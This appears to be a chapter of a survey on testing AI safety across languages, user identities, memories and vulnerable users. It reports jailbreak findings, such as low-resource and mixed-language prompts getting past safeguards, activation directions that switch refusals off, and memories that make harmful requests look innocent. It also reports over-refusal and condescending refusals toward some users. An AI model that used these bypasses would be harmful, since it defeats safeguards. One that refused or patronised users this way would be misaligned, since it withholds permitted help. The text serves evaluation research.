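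Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa, at 44.6% compared with 37.1%. Said and Sani describe this difference as significant, but in an ordinary comparison of two samples of 240, a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. They also relied mainly on a language model to judge the answers, and its mistakes may differ between the languages. The drop for GPT-5.1 is still large enough to take seriously. Its successor, GPT-5.2, showed no gap on MultiJail's translated prompts, so a good result on such prompts may not carry over to local requests in another language.

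Safety tests translated from English miss some local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. To find such failures, testers need help from people who know which products, scams and insults are common where the system will be used.

### Why safeguards fail in some languages

A model might answer a harmful request in Twi because it doesn't internally represent the request as harmful, or because it does but that representation fails to trigger a refusal. The two explanations call for different repairs, and two groups of researchers examined the internals of small open models to find out which applies.

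Both groups used activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from a prompt. Researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space along which harmful prompts tend to score higher. In earlier experiments by Arditi and colleagues, removing this direction suppressed refusals and adding it caused them.

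Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, pairs literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers rewrote for local use. If r_en is the English difference between the averages and r_ℓ the difference in another language, then

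retained signal = 100% × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

The dot product measures how far the difference in the other language extends along the English direction. A value of 100% means the same shift as in English, and a negative value means harmful prompts shift the opposite way. Oppong and colleagues give figures for versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For literal translations, the retained signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localised prompts gave similar results, so cultural rewording was not the main cause of the loss.

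Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, reached a more hopeful conclusion after testing three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt along it. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These included some languages in which the model rarely refused.

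Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, often too low to reach the range where the model refuses. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, the model refused many of the harmful prompts it had previously failed to refuse, although they had to add more of it for these languages. The harmfulness signal was therefore present in many cases but too weak to trigger a refusal.

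These two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest because they use different measures. Suppose harmful prompts score on average 10 units above harmless ones in English, but 0.8 units above in Twi. Twi then retains 8% of the English signal. But if Twi scores vary by 0.2 units around the average within each group, a classifier can still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

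The difference in measures can't explain the negative values. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Amharic prompts scored lower than harmless ones along the English direction in both Llama and Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in the same model families, using different prompts, different layers and a direction drawn from ten languages. Oppong and colleagues also warn that these models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations. I give more weight to Aziz and colleagues' findings because they changed the activations and observed the effect on refusals, while the LoDNA results are correlations.

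Larger models sometimes show a similar failure in their written reasoning. Lee and colleagues examined cases where the same model behaved safely in one version of a task and unsafely in another. In roughly a third of the cases with visible reasoning, the reasoning identified the jailbreak tactic but the response didn't reflect that recognition. A language model classified the cases, so the share is approximate.

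These findings are compatible with the closed gap on MultiJail. That test counted unsafe answers, mostly from large models, and its low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The studies of activations used small open models, included languages with far less text, and measured internal signals or refusals. The results agree for Llama 3.1-8B, which had the largest gap on MultiJail. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, it refused 83.5% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 32.5% in low-resource ones. The results differ for Gemma-2-9B, which had a gap of 0.7 points on MultiJail, while its refusals in the other tests fell from 94.5% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is the choice of languages, since it still refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili but only 54.9% in Burmese. Also, when a model doesn't refuse, its answer can be confused and harmless.

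### Safety training in more languages

The most direct repair is to include more languages in safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues made Apertus-8B much safer with multilingual training, but they compared stages of training, which doesn't isolate the benefit of adding languages. Data quality seems to matter more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, researchers trained multilingual models to copy an OpenAI model's refusals. When the refusals were unfiltered, jailbreak success rose by as much as 16.6 points because ambiguous answers interfered with training.

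The benefit may not extend beyond the languages in the training data. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It measured whether each model gave a higher probability to a prewritten reply that agreed with the user or to one that disagreed or refused. Four models favoured the agreeing reply more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For Gemma 3 12B and the Indian model Sarvam-M, which had training aimed at low-resource languages, the difference was within about one point. In languages almost absent from the training data, such as Khmer and Lao, the gap returned, and for Sarvam-M it reached 36.4 points. Sycophancy differs from answering harmful requests, but the result is a reason to test safety in languages beyond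 those a developer trained on.

Over-refusal is the usual side effect of repairing safety in a new language, as it was for Zbib and colleagues' Arabic models, so each new language needs its own test set of harmless prompts. Fine-tuning in one language also sometimes weakens safety in others, which a later section covers.

### Recalibrating activations

If the harmfulness signal is present but weak, a developer can strengthen it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations. Otherwise it removes the direction, which makes refusal less likely. The table shows average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages.

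| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

The method improved all three models, with little extra over-refusal in Gemma and Llama. It slowed them by no more than about 2% and hardly changed their scores on a general knowledge test. The examples from the target language matter a great deal for Llama. Without them, Llama refused only 24.3% of harmful prompts, fewer than it did without the method.

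The repair again worked less well in some languages than the averages suggest. Afterwards, Qwen refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic, and it refused 48.6% of harmless ones in Yoruba. The causes of the remaining failures also differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through, so better calibration could help. In Qwen, about two-thirds had the correct label and the extra signal but the model still didn't refuse, so a stronger threshold can't fix those cases.

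Recalibration suits a developer who has access to the activations and can find 64 good examples in a language, but it doesn't help a customer of a hosted model. Aziz and colleagues tested only ordinary harmful prompts, so we don't know whether the repair withstands jailbreaks.

### Multilingual guard models

A guard model can protect a system whose weights and activations are inaccessible. Sabadin and colleagues note that developers claim coverage of 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. But much of the multilingual training data for such guards is machine-translated from English, and the number of languages a guard covers is a poor guide to its accuracy in any one of them.

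Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guards, in eleven languages. The test cases distinguish what a message does from how it looks. For example, the same slur appears in an attack and in an expression of solidarity. The systems did worse than individual native speakers at telling harmful cases from harmless ones in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

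Testers also have to measure both missed harmful messages and false alarms. A guard that processes a language poorly may flag almost nothing in it, so it raises few false alarms and looks fair while letting harmful messages through. Making the guard more sensitive in that language can block ordinary messages. These tests covered hateful messages, and a later section covers child safety across languages.

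Guards built for a region seem to do better than general ones. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, trained on local and translated prompts from Southeast Asia, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard, Meta's general guard. LionGuard 2, a guard for Singapore, performed worse with naively translated training data, its developers found. Translating users' messages had better results. Bell and colleagues found that translating messages into English before classifying them worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Testers could easily try this as a baseline, although translation can erase the local meaning that makes a message harmful.

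### Dialects and mixed languages

Even full coverage of English doesn't guarantee equal treatment of its dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on common hate-speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People labelling these tweets called fewer of them offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. This evidence is old and concerns social media posts, but a chatbot guard trained on similar labels could block harmless requests from people who write in that dialect.

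Many people also switch languages within a message. Lemofouet and colleagues report a study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards in 67% of cases and GPT-4's in 40%. Both models are obsolete, and the effect varied with the languages and the structure of the prompt. People in much of Africa normally mix languages when they talk, so testers should treat mixing as ordinary use as well as a possible attack. People who mix these languages every day would write the most realistic test prompts, both harmful and harmless.

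## Testing whether the model treats users differently

Things about a person other than their language can also change a model's answer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant treats Muslims worse than other people. She could put "I am a Muslim" before each question. She could ask questions about Muslims, or about a man called Mohammed, without describing the person asking. Or she could give the assistant earlier chats in which the user talked about his plans for Ramadan.

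These tests measure different things, although people often describe them all as tests of bias against users. A stated-identity test shows whether a description of the user changes the service they get. A mentioned-group test shows how the model handles a topic, so a failure affects anyone who writes about the group, including its own members. A memory test shows whether stored facts change the response to a request that doesn't mention them.

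### Changing the stated identity of the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another, written in broken English, described a man with little schooling from a Russian village. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

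In one part of the experiment, the researchers kept the wording and hobbies nearly the same and changed only education and country. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
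| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the Iranian with little education, but by less than a point for the highly educated one. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 66.2% for the less educated Iranian and 78.2% without a biography. GPT-4 showed no significant differences on either set, but its SciQ accuracy fell slightly, to between 93.1% and 94.1%, with a different group of biographies for less educated people from the US, Iran and China.

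The results for Llama show why "no biography" is a poor baseline. Compared with that baseline, Llama's SciQ accuracy dropped by 21 points even for the highly educated American, who got worse answers than the less educated one. All four biographies in this set lowered its accuracy, yet it scored between 89.1% and 90.8% with another set, which described highly educated people from the US, Iran and China. Something other than education, such as the wording or the hobbies, probably caused much of the drop. Measuring the effect of a trait requires comparing two biographies that differ only in that trait. On this comparison, Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the highly educated one, and 2.4 points lower for the less educated American.

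Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. For example, it refused to tell the Russian villager which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, although it answered correctly for other users. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions for every type of user, and Llama refused 2.0% without a biography and no more than that with any type of biography.

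The set-up presented the biography and the question as one block of text, so in some replies Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play. When asked how to beat inflation, for example, Claude answered in broken English, in the first person, with remarks about life "in my village". The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves this way, although an assistant that keeps user profiles could receive similar text automatically.

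*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) later tested part of this question on newer models by changing the fluency of the prompts instead of describing the user. The researchers gave 190,911 variants of real writing requests to 34 open-weight models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality. This supports the earlier finding on English proficiency, but only for writing quality, not for facts or refusals.

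*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stating a user's identity and implying it through dialect. The study asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, Singaporean or white. In others, the instruction was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. The refusal rate rose when the user said he was Black, but fell close to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English.

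The sentences were harmless, so fewer refusals mostly meant better service. The experiment doesn't show that dialect gets harmful requests past the safeguards, so Haq and Saldías's name for the effect, "dialect jailbreak", is misleading. The completions for dialect prompts were also more negative, especially on politics and religion, so people who write in dialect may see more hostile text. Only one instruction sentence was in dialect, and the researchers drafted it with a language model, so people who write naturally in these dialects may get different results.

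None of this settles whether current frontier models still give worse answers to less educated foreigners. The closest evidence is from *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, which found that a short biography alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's refusals of harmless tasks by about 10 points. However, the biographies differed in whether they mentioned a mental health condition, not in education or nationality.

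Testers should also keep these experiments separate from ones in which the model plays a person. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models fill in a survey on abortion stigma as 627 different personas. Llama-3.1-8B failed to complete at least one of three runs for 8.1% of the white personas and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". No other model refused. Models also differed in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), where some never refused a harmless task when given a Black persona and others refused 40% of the time. Identity words can therefore trigger refusals, but these results don't show how a model treats a user who has that identity.

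### Changing which group the prompt mentions

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether a name alone could cause a refusal. They started from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and neutral statements about minority groups that Meta had used to check the safety of Llama 2. They used the stereotypes in it to write harmless sentences for the model to complete, such as one about a person who "got into the plane to" do something. Adding names associated with different groups to every sentence gave 1,792 prompts. They sent each prompt three times to each of three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and to the older Llama 1, and labelled all 21,504 responses by hand.

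The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat refused 22%, 27% and 40% of the prompts when they contained Muslim names, but 2%, 4% and 26% of the same prompts when they contained White American names. Only the names changed, so they caused the gaps of 14 to 23 points. Popular Muslim names such as Mohammed and Fatima led to more refusals than less common ones such as Shaheen.

The researchers counted a refusal separately if its explanation was harmful. When the sentence was about Mohammed signing his children up for an activity, the 70B model declined to suggest activities "that may promote harmful or violent behavior", but for John it suggested an art class. Harmful refusals occurred in 9%, 2% and 10% of cases with Muslim names, and in 0%, 0% and 6% with White names. A standard toxicity classifier rated every response as harmless, because the refusals were polite. To detect this kind of harm,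 a judge needs to see the prompt, and should preferably also see the response to the same prompt with another name.

Chehbouni and colleagues warn that a financial chatbot could refuse to deal with a client called Mohammed. That is plausible, but the names in their prompts belonged to people mentioned in the sentences, not to users. A bank would need a stated-identity test to find out whether its chatbot treats clients this way.

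Their models are obsolete too, but later ones have similar problems. Al Hasan and Biswas ran about 251,000 ToxiGen statements on 13 groups through open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latino people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70B Llama model, also reports that, among religious groups, models refused prompts about Jews and Muslims most often.

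The 16.32% and 11.52% cover only harmless prompts. If a tester mixes harmless and toxic prompts, a group can have a high refusal rate simply because more of the prompts about it are toxic. The usual correction calculates what the refusal rate for each group would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole dataset:

adjusted rate(group) = Σₜ P(refusal | group, t) × P(t),

where t is either "harmless" or "toxic" and P(t) is its share of all prompts. Here is an invented example in which half of all prompts are toxic.

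| Group | Toxic share of its prompts | Refusal rate, harmless prompts | Refusal rate, toxic prompts | Observed rate | Adjusted rate | Observed minus adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 60% | 45% | 35% | +10 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 35% | −10 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The model treats groups A and B identically, but their observed rates differ by 20 points. This difference disappears after adjustment. Groups A and C have the same observed rate, but the model refuses three times as many harmless prompts about C as about A. The adjusted rates show this difference in treatment.

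Al Hasan and Biswas report the last column of this table, which they call the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap. In one place they describe positive values as a sign that the model over-protects a group. This is a mistake, as a little algebra shows:

gap = [P(refusal | group, toxic) − P(refusal | group, harmless)] × [P(toxic | group) − P(toxic)].

The second bracket depends only on the dataset. If a group's prompts are as toxic as the average, the gap is zero no matter how unfairly the model treats the group, as with C. The gap therefore measures how far the dataset's composition distorts the observed rate. A tester comparing groups should use the adjusted rates or report harmless and toxic prompts separately. In this audit the distortion was small, at most 1.16 points in the published table, because about half of the ToxiGen prompts are toxic and the mix varies little between groups.

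The adjustment also can't correct for differences among the harmless prompts. The prompts about Jewish people may concern more sensitive subjects than those about other groups, which could explain part of the 16.32%. Chehbouni and colleagues avoided this problem by putting different names into the same sentence.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from attacks, but their figures give this little support. Airavata-7B responded harmfully to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model, but no other model's rate was clearly highest for a disability group. DeepSeek-R1-7B responded harmfully to 0.05% of the prompts about people with mental disabilities and 0.59% of those about Jewish people. When rates are this low, the choice of judge could easily affect them more than the group does, since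 the two judges in this audit produced rates that differed tenfold for the same Llama-3.1-8B responses.

### Changing what the system remembers

As the first section described, GPT-4o gave harmful answers more often when it had harmless memories of a user's life. Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation, in which a true and innocent fact about the user makes a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. In their example, the system remembers that the user likes hiking, so the model treats a harmful request as a question about campfires.

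The benchmark, PS-Bench, has 750 harmful requests in eight categories, from self-harm to financial crime, and ten fictional users with long chat histories. For each request, the memory system retrieves three memories. The baseline has the same instructions but no information about the user, so the comparison isolates the effect of the memories. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and it agreed with people on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

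| Model | Unsafe responses, no memories | With memories, range over five memory systems | With Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 21.4% |

Every memory system made every model less safe on average. The largest increase was DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 9.0% to 30.9%, or about 22 points, which the researchers report as a 243.7% increase.

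Guo and colleagues attribute Mem0's lead on four of the five models to its abstract memories, but another system, A-Mem, did better on GPT-4o, with 24.5%. They describe A-Mem as storing detailed episodes, which by their explanation should make it less safe. The systems also differ in how they organise and retrieve memories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstraction. A developer choosing a memory system should test it with the model it will run on.

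The subject of the memories also affects how often the model gives harmful answers. The researchers wrote 50 more conversations with no harmful content, each about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness, and tested them with GPT-4o and a memory system called LDAgent. Harmful answers became more common mainly when the theme was related to the request, as money trouble is to a request about financial crime. For requests on other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell. Testing with only random chat histories may therefore miss the combinations most likely to produce harmful answers.

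Qwen3-8B's activations fit this explanation. Without memories, its activations for harmful requests resembled those for other malicious prompts, but adding memories moved them towards those for harmless prompts. This is similar to the weaker harmfulness signal in low-resource languages. However, the researchers only observed the shift and didn't test whether reversing it restores refusals.

They also had a language model write 1,986 harmful requests to fit the users' lives. Without memories, Qwen3-235B handled these about as safely as the original requests. With memories, it gave harmful answers much more often. The increase was largest for Deborah, a fictional user who has lost close family and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support, and small for Evan, whose chats are mostly about daily routines. Results for two invented characters can't show which real users are most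 at risk. Guo and colleagues also told the model writing the requests to hide a harmful purpose inside an innocent-looking request. They don't consider this an attack, but the set combines memory with disguise, so its results shouldn't be taken to represent ordinary use.

### Keeping memories from excusing harmful requests

The most direct remedy is to check whether a memory makes a harmful request look innocent. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the system identifies retrieved memories that could have this effect. It keeps them but adds a short reminder that personal information must not justify or soften an unsafe request. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced unsafe responses from 28.7% to 19.6% for the memory system MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem.

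The first two results are below the 23.1% that the model had without memories, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably makes the model more cautious in general. Adding a similar reminder to the baseline would show how much of the benefit comes from general caution. The evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal, which extra caution would make worse. It did measure how well the system answered questions about past conversations. The scores for MemOS and MemU hardly changed, but A-Mem's fell from 30.0 to 24.4 out of 100.

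Another approach is to organise the memories by topic. Many assistants insert all their stored memories of a user as one list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the list under headings such as health, finance and employment, and let a model add new headings where needed. Across seven models, a memory from one area of life had wrongly influenced an answer about another in an average of 56.2% of responses, and sorting the memories reduced this by 8.8 percentage points. It also slightly reduced how often the models failed to use a relevant memory, from 23.3% of cases to 20.7%.

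Inserting only the memories most similar to the question reduced the unwanted influence much further, to 24.4%. But the models then failed to use relevant memories in 71.3% of cases, largely because the filter had removed them. Sorting the memories under headings only reduced the failure rate for sycophancy towards beliefs stored in memory from 96.5% to around 95%.

Hannoon and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, and headings may not help with them. Headings separate memories about different areas of life, but intent legitimation is strongest when the memory and the request concern the same area. Money worries, for example, would sit under "finance", which a model would also consult when someone asks about tax fraud. The check for falsely inferred good intent addresses this case directly, so it seems the better choice for safety. Structured memory is still useful for keeping irrelevant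 personal details out of answers.

Any remedy needs to be tested with realistic histories. PS-Bench relies partly on synthetic conversations and poses each harmful request on its own, not within a conversation. The benchmark that Hannoon and colleagues used has at most 16 memories per question, while a real assistant may accumulate hundreds. A better test would run each request with no memories, with unrelated memories, and with memories that match the request and are about as long as the unrelated ones. The unrelated memories would show whether extra text alone changes the result. Harmless requests should be tested under the same conditions, because personal information can also make models refuse more, as the biographies did.

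### When different treatment is justified

A hospital pharmacist may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, and it isn't necessarily unfair if an assistant gives her a fuller answer than it gives an anonymous user. This depends on whether the information about her changes the risk. Suppose 1% of the people who ask such a question mean harm, and 30% of the legitimate askers but only 1% of the malicious ones have a hospital login. The chance that someone with a login means harm is then about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 100 for all askers.

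Suppose that users can type "I am a pharmacist" without proof, and that 30% of the legitimate askers and 60% of the malicious ones do so. Someone who makes the claim then has a 2% chance of meaning harm, twice the average. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a verified credential can justify a different answer when an unverified claim may not.

Professional context can also make a model less useful to professionals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes tests in which small models that a court could run on its own computers received the same requests on five sensitive topics, with and without an opening that mentioned a supreme court. With the opening, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 84 to 232 in French and from 82 to 262 in German. Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B also refused significantly more, while Qwen 3 8B hardly refused at all. If only court staff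 can use the system, the extra refusals have no safety justification, because the court context is credible and makes a legitimate purpose more likely.

A difference in treatment is most clearly unjustified when the answer is equally harmless for everyone. Knowing when ovulation occurs is no more dangerous to a Russian villager than to a neuroscientist. Claude sometimes explained its refusal to answer such questions by saying that it didn't want to mislead someone unfamiliar with the subject. But it gave other users the correct answer, so the refusal only withheld information. The same applies when changing only the name turns an answer into a refusal.

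Other cases, covered in the next section, are harder because the same answer can do more harm to a child or a person in crisis. A developer who wants the model to treat such users differently should state in advance which information matters, for which requests and why. The tester can then compare requests to which the reason applies with requests to which it doesn't. For example, if a history of depression justifies caution about medication doses, the model should become more careful about doses but not about tax forms. Claude Opus 4.5 refused more harmless tasks when the biography disclosed a mental health condition, but without this comparison there is no good reason to think the extra refusals protected users.

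## Testing whether an answer is safe for vulnerable adults and children

Advice to eat a little less, walk more and weigh themselves once a week is reasonable for most adults who want to lose weight. The same advice can trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia, so an assistant that gives both people the same answer puts the second at risk.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) defines user-welfare safety as how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances. In one test case, Aisha, a fictional 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, asks about dieting. The model's answer told her to weigh herself, measure her waist and cut calories, and only at the end advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional. A judge that was not given Aisha's profile rated the answer 5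 out of 7 for safety. The rating fell to 2 or 3 when the profile was included.

### Giving the judge the user's circumstances

Kempermann and colleagues wrote 48 questions based on what people ask on Reddit, covering eight themes that included debt, buying a home, dieting and drinking. They recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The recruits filled in 14 details for each client, such as age, income, debt, health and family. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as a low income, isolation and a chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme, 72 in all.

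GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without information about the user. OpenAI's o3 model then judged each answer with and without a profile of the user. It rated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it, and combined these ratings into a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Both runs used the same answers, so only the judge's information and instructions differed.

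| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

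For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, they fell by up to a point on health and hardly at all on finance.

Part of the drop may come from the judge's instructions. When o3 had a profile, it was allowed to subtract a point for a highly vulnerable user and add one for a user with strong resources. Its ratings of likelihood and safeguards already reflected the profile, so this rule could count the same vulnerability twice. If o3 always applied it, the rule would explain about half of the drop for highly vulnerable users and the whole rise for the least vulnerable. Testers who reuse the method should remove the rule.

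The main limit is that the scores come from a single model judge, which the researchers didn't validate against human experts. In another of their cases, James, a single father with $3,500 of credit card debt, asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer recommended putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this a guaranteed loss, because his card charges over 20% interest and savings earn about 4%. On $3,500, the difference is roughly $560 a year. But the answer's next step was to pay off high-interest debt, so a financial adviser might rate the answer safer than the judge did.

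Similar failures occur with real users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares safety scores given with and without a user profile for real ChatGPT conversations in four countries of the Global South. Four conversations fell from the highest score to the lowest when the judge received the profile. Some contained generic advice that was medically wrong for that person, and others contained supportive-sounding replies to users whose profiles recorded an acute mental health problem. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

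### When users describe themselves

People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, which might make the answers safer. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. Ten professionals per theme ranked the profile's 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because the two top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

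With five facts in the prompt, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from the judge without the profile. The average gap between the two judgements roughly halved for finance, from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health, it fell from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini.

The remaining gap may overstate the hidden risk, because the measure seems to ignore which judgement was higher. For the least vulnerable users asking Claude about health, the gap was 0.90 before the prompt included any facts about them, although the average scores differed by only 0.14. The scores themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that telling the model about one's circumstances helps but doesn't make its advice as safe for vulnerable people as for others.

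The experiment may also overestimate how much users disclose. Participants said what they would mention, but someone hiding an eating disorder might leave out the most important fact.

### Testing whether the model uses what it knows

An assistant with a stored user profile doesn't depend on what the user mentions, but it has to apply the information in the profile. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench to test this. The benchmark has 157 profiles, each with a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that would be safe to fulfil for most people but risky for the person in the profile. For example, someone with depression asks what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous. The safety score is the share of these requests that the model refuses. The helpfulness score is the share of 429 requests that it fulfils for users with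 ordinary profiles, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record.

The 18 models averaged 18.6% for safety and 81.6% for helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest, at 63.8%, but fulfilled only 69.5% of the ordinary users' requests. On average, the models refused 42.7% of requests that could assist a crime and only 10.3% of those that endangered physical health. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

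A bigger problem is that the benchmark counts only refusals as safe. A good answer to Aisha would probably acknowledge her recovery, leave out the weighing and suggest that she talk to her therapist. A judge that sorts answers into "refused" and "fulfilled" can't measure how well a model does this. The benchmark also counts it as a failure when an assistant helps someone with depression buy ingredients for a margarita. Alcohol can worsen depression, but many adults with depression would reasonably object to a shopping assistant that refused to sell it to them.

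U-SafeBench also doesn't measure whether models refuse harmless requests from vulnerable people, because its helpfulness test uses only ordinary profiles. A tester should add requests from vulnerable people for which their condition is irrelevant, as in the comparison at the end of the previous section.

### Answers for children aged 7 to 11

If a child asks how babies are made, an answer that would suit an adult may be far too explicit. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, introduced KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask about subjects such as bullying, self-harm, privacy and school. They put each question to 13 models in three ways:

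- With no cue, nothing indicates that the user is a child.
- With an implicit cue, the question contains a hint, such as a remark about a school friend's drawing.
- With explicit age, the system prompt tells the model that it is responding to a child aged 7–11.

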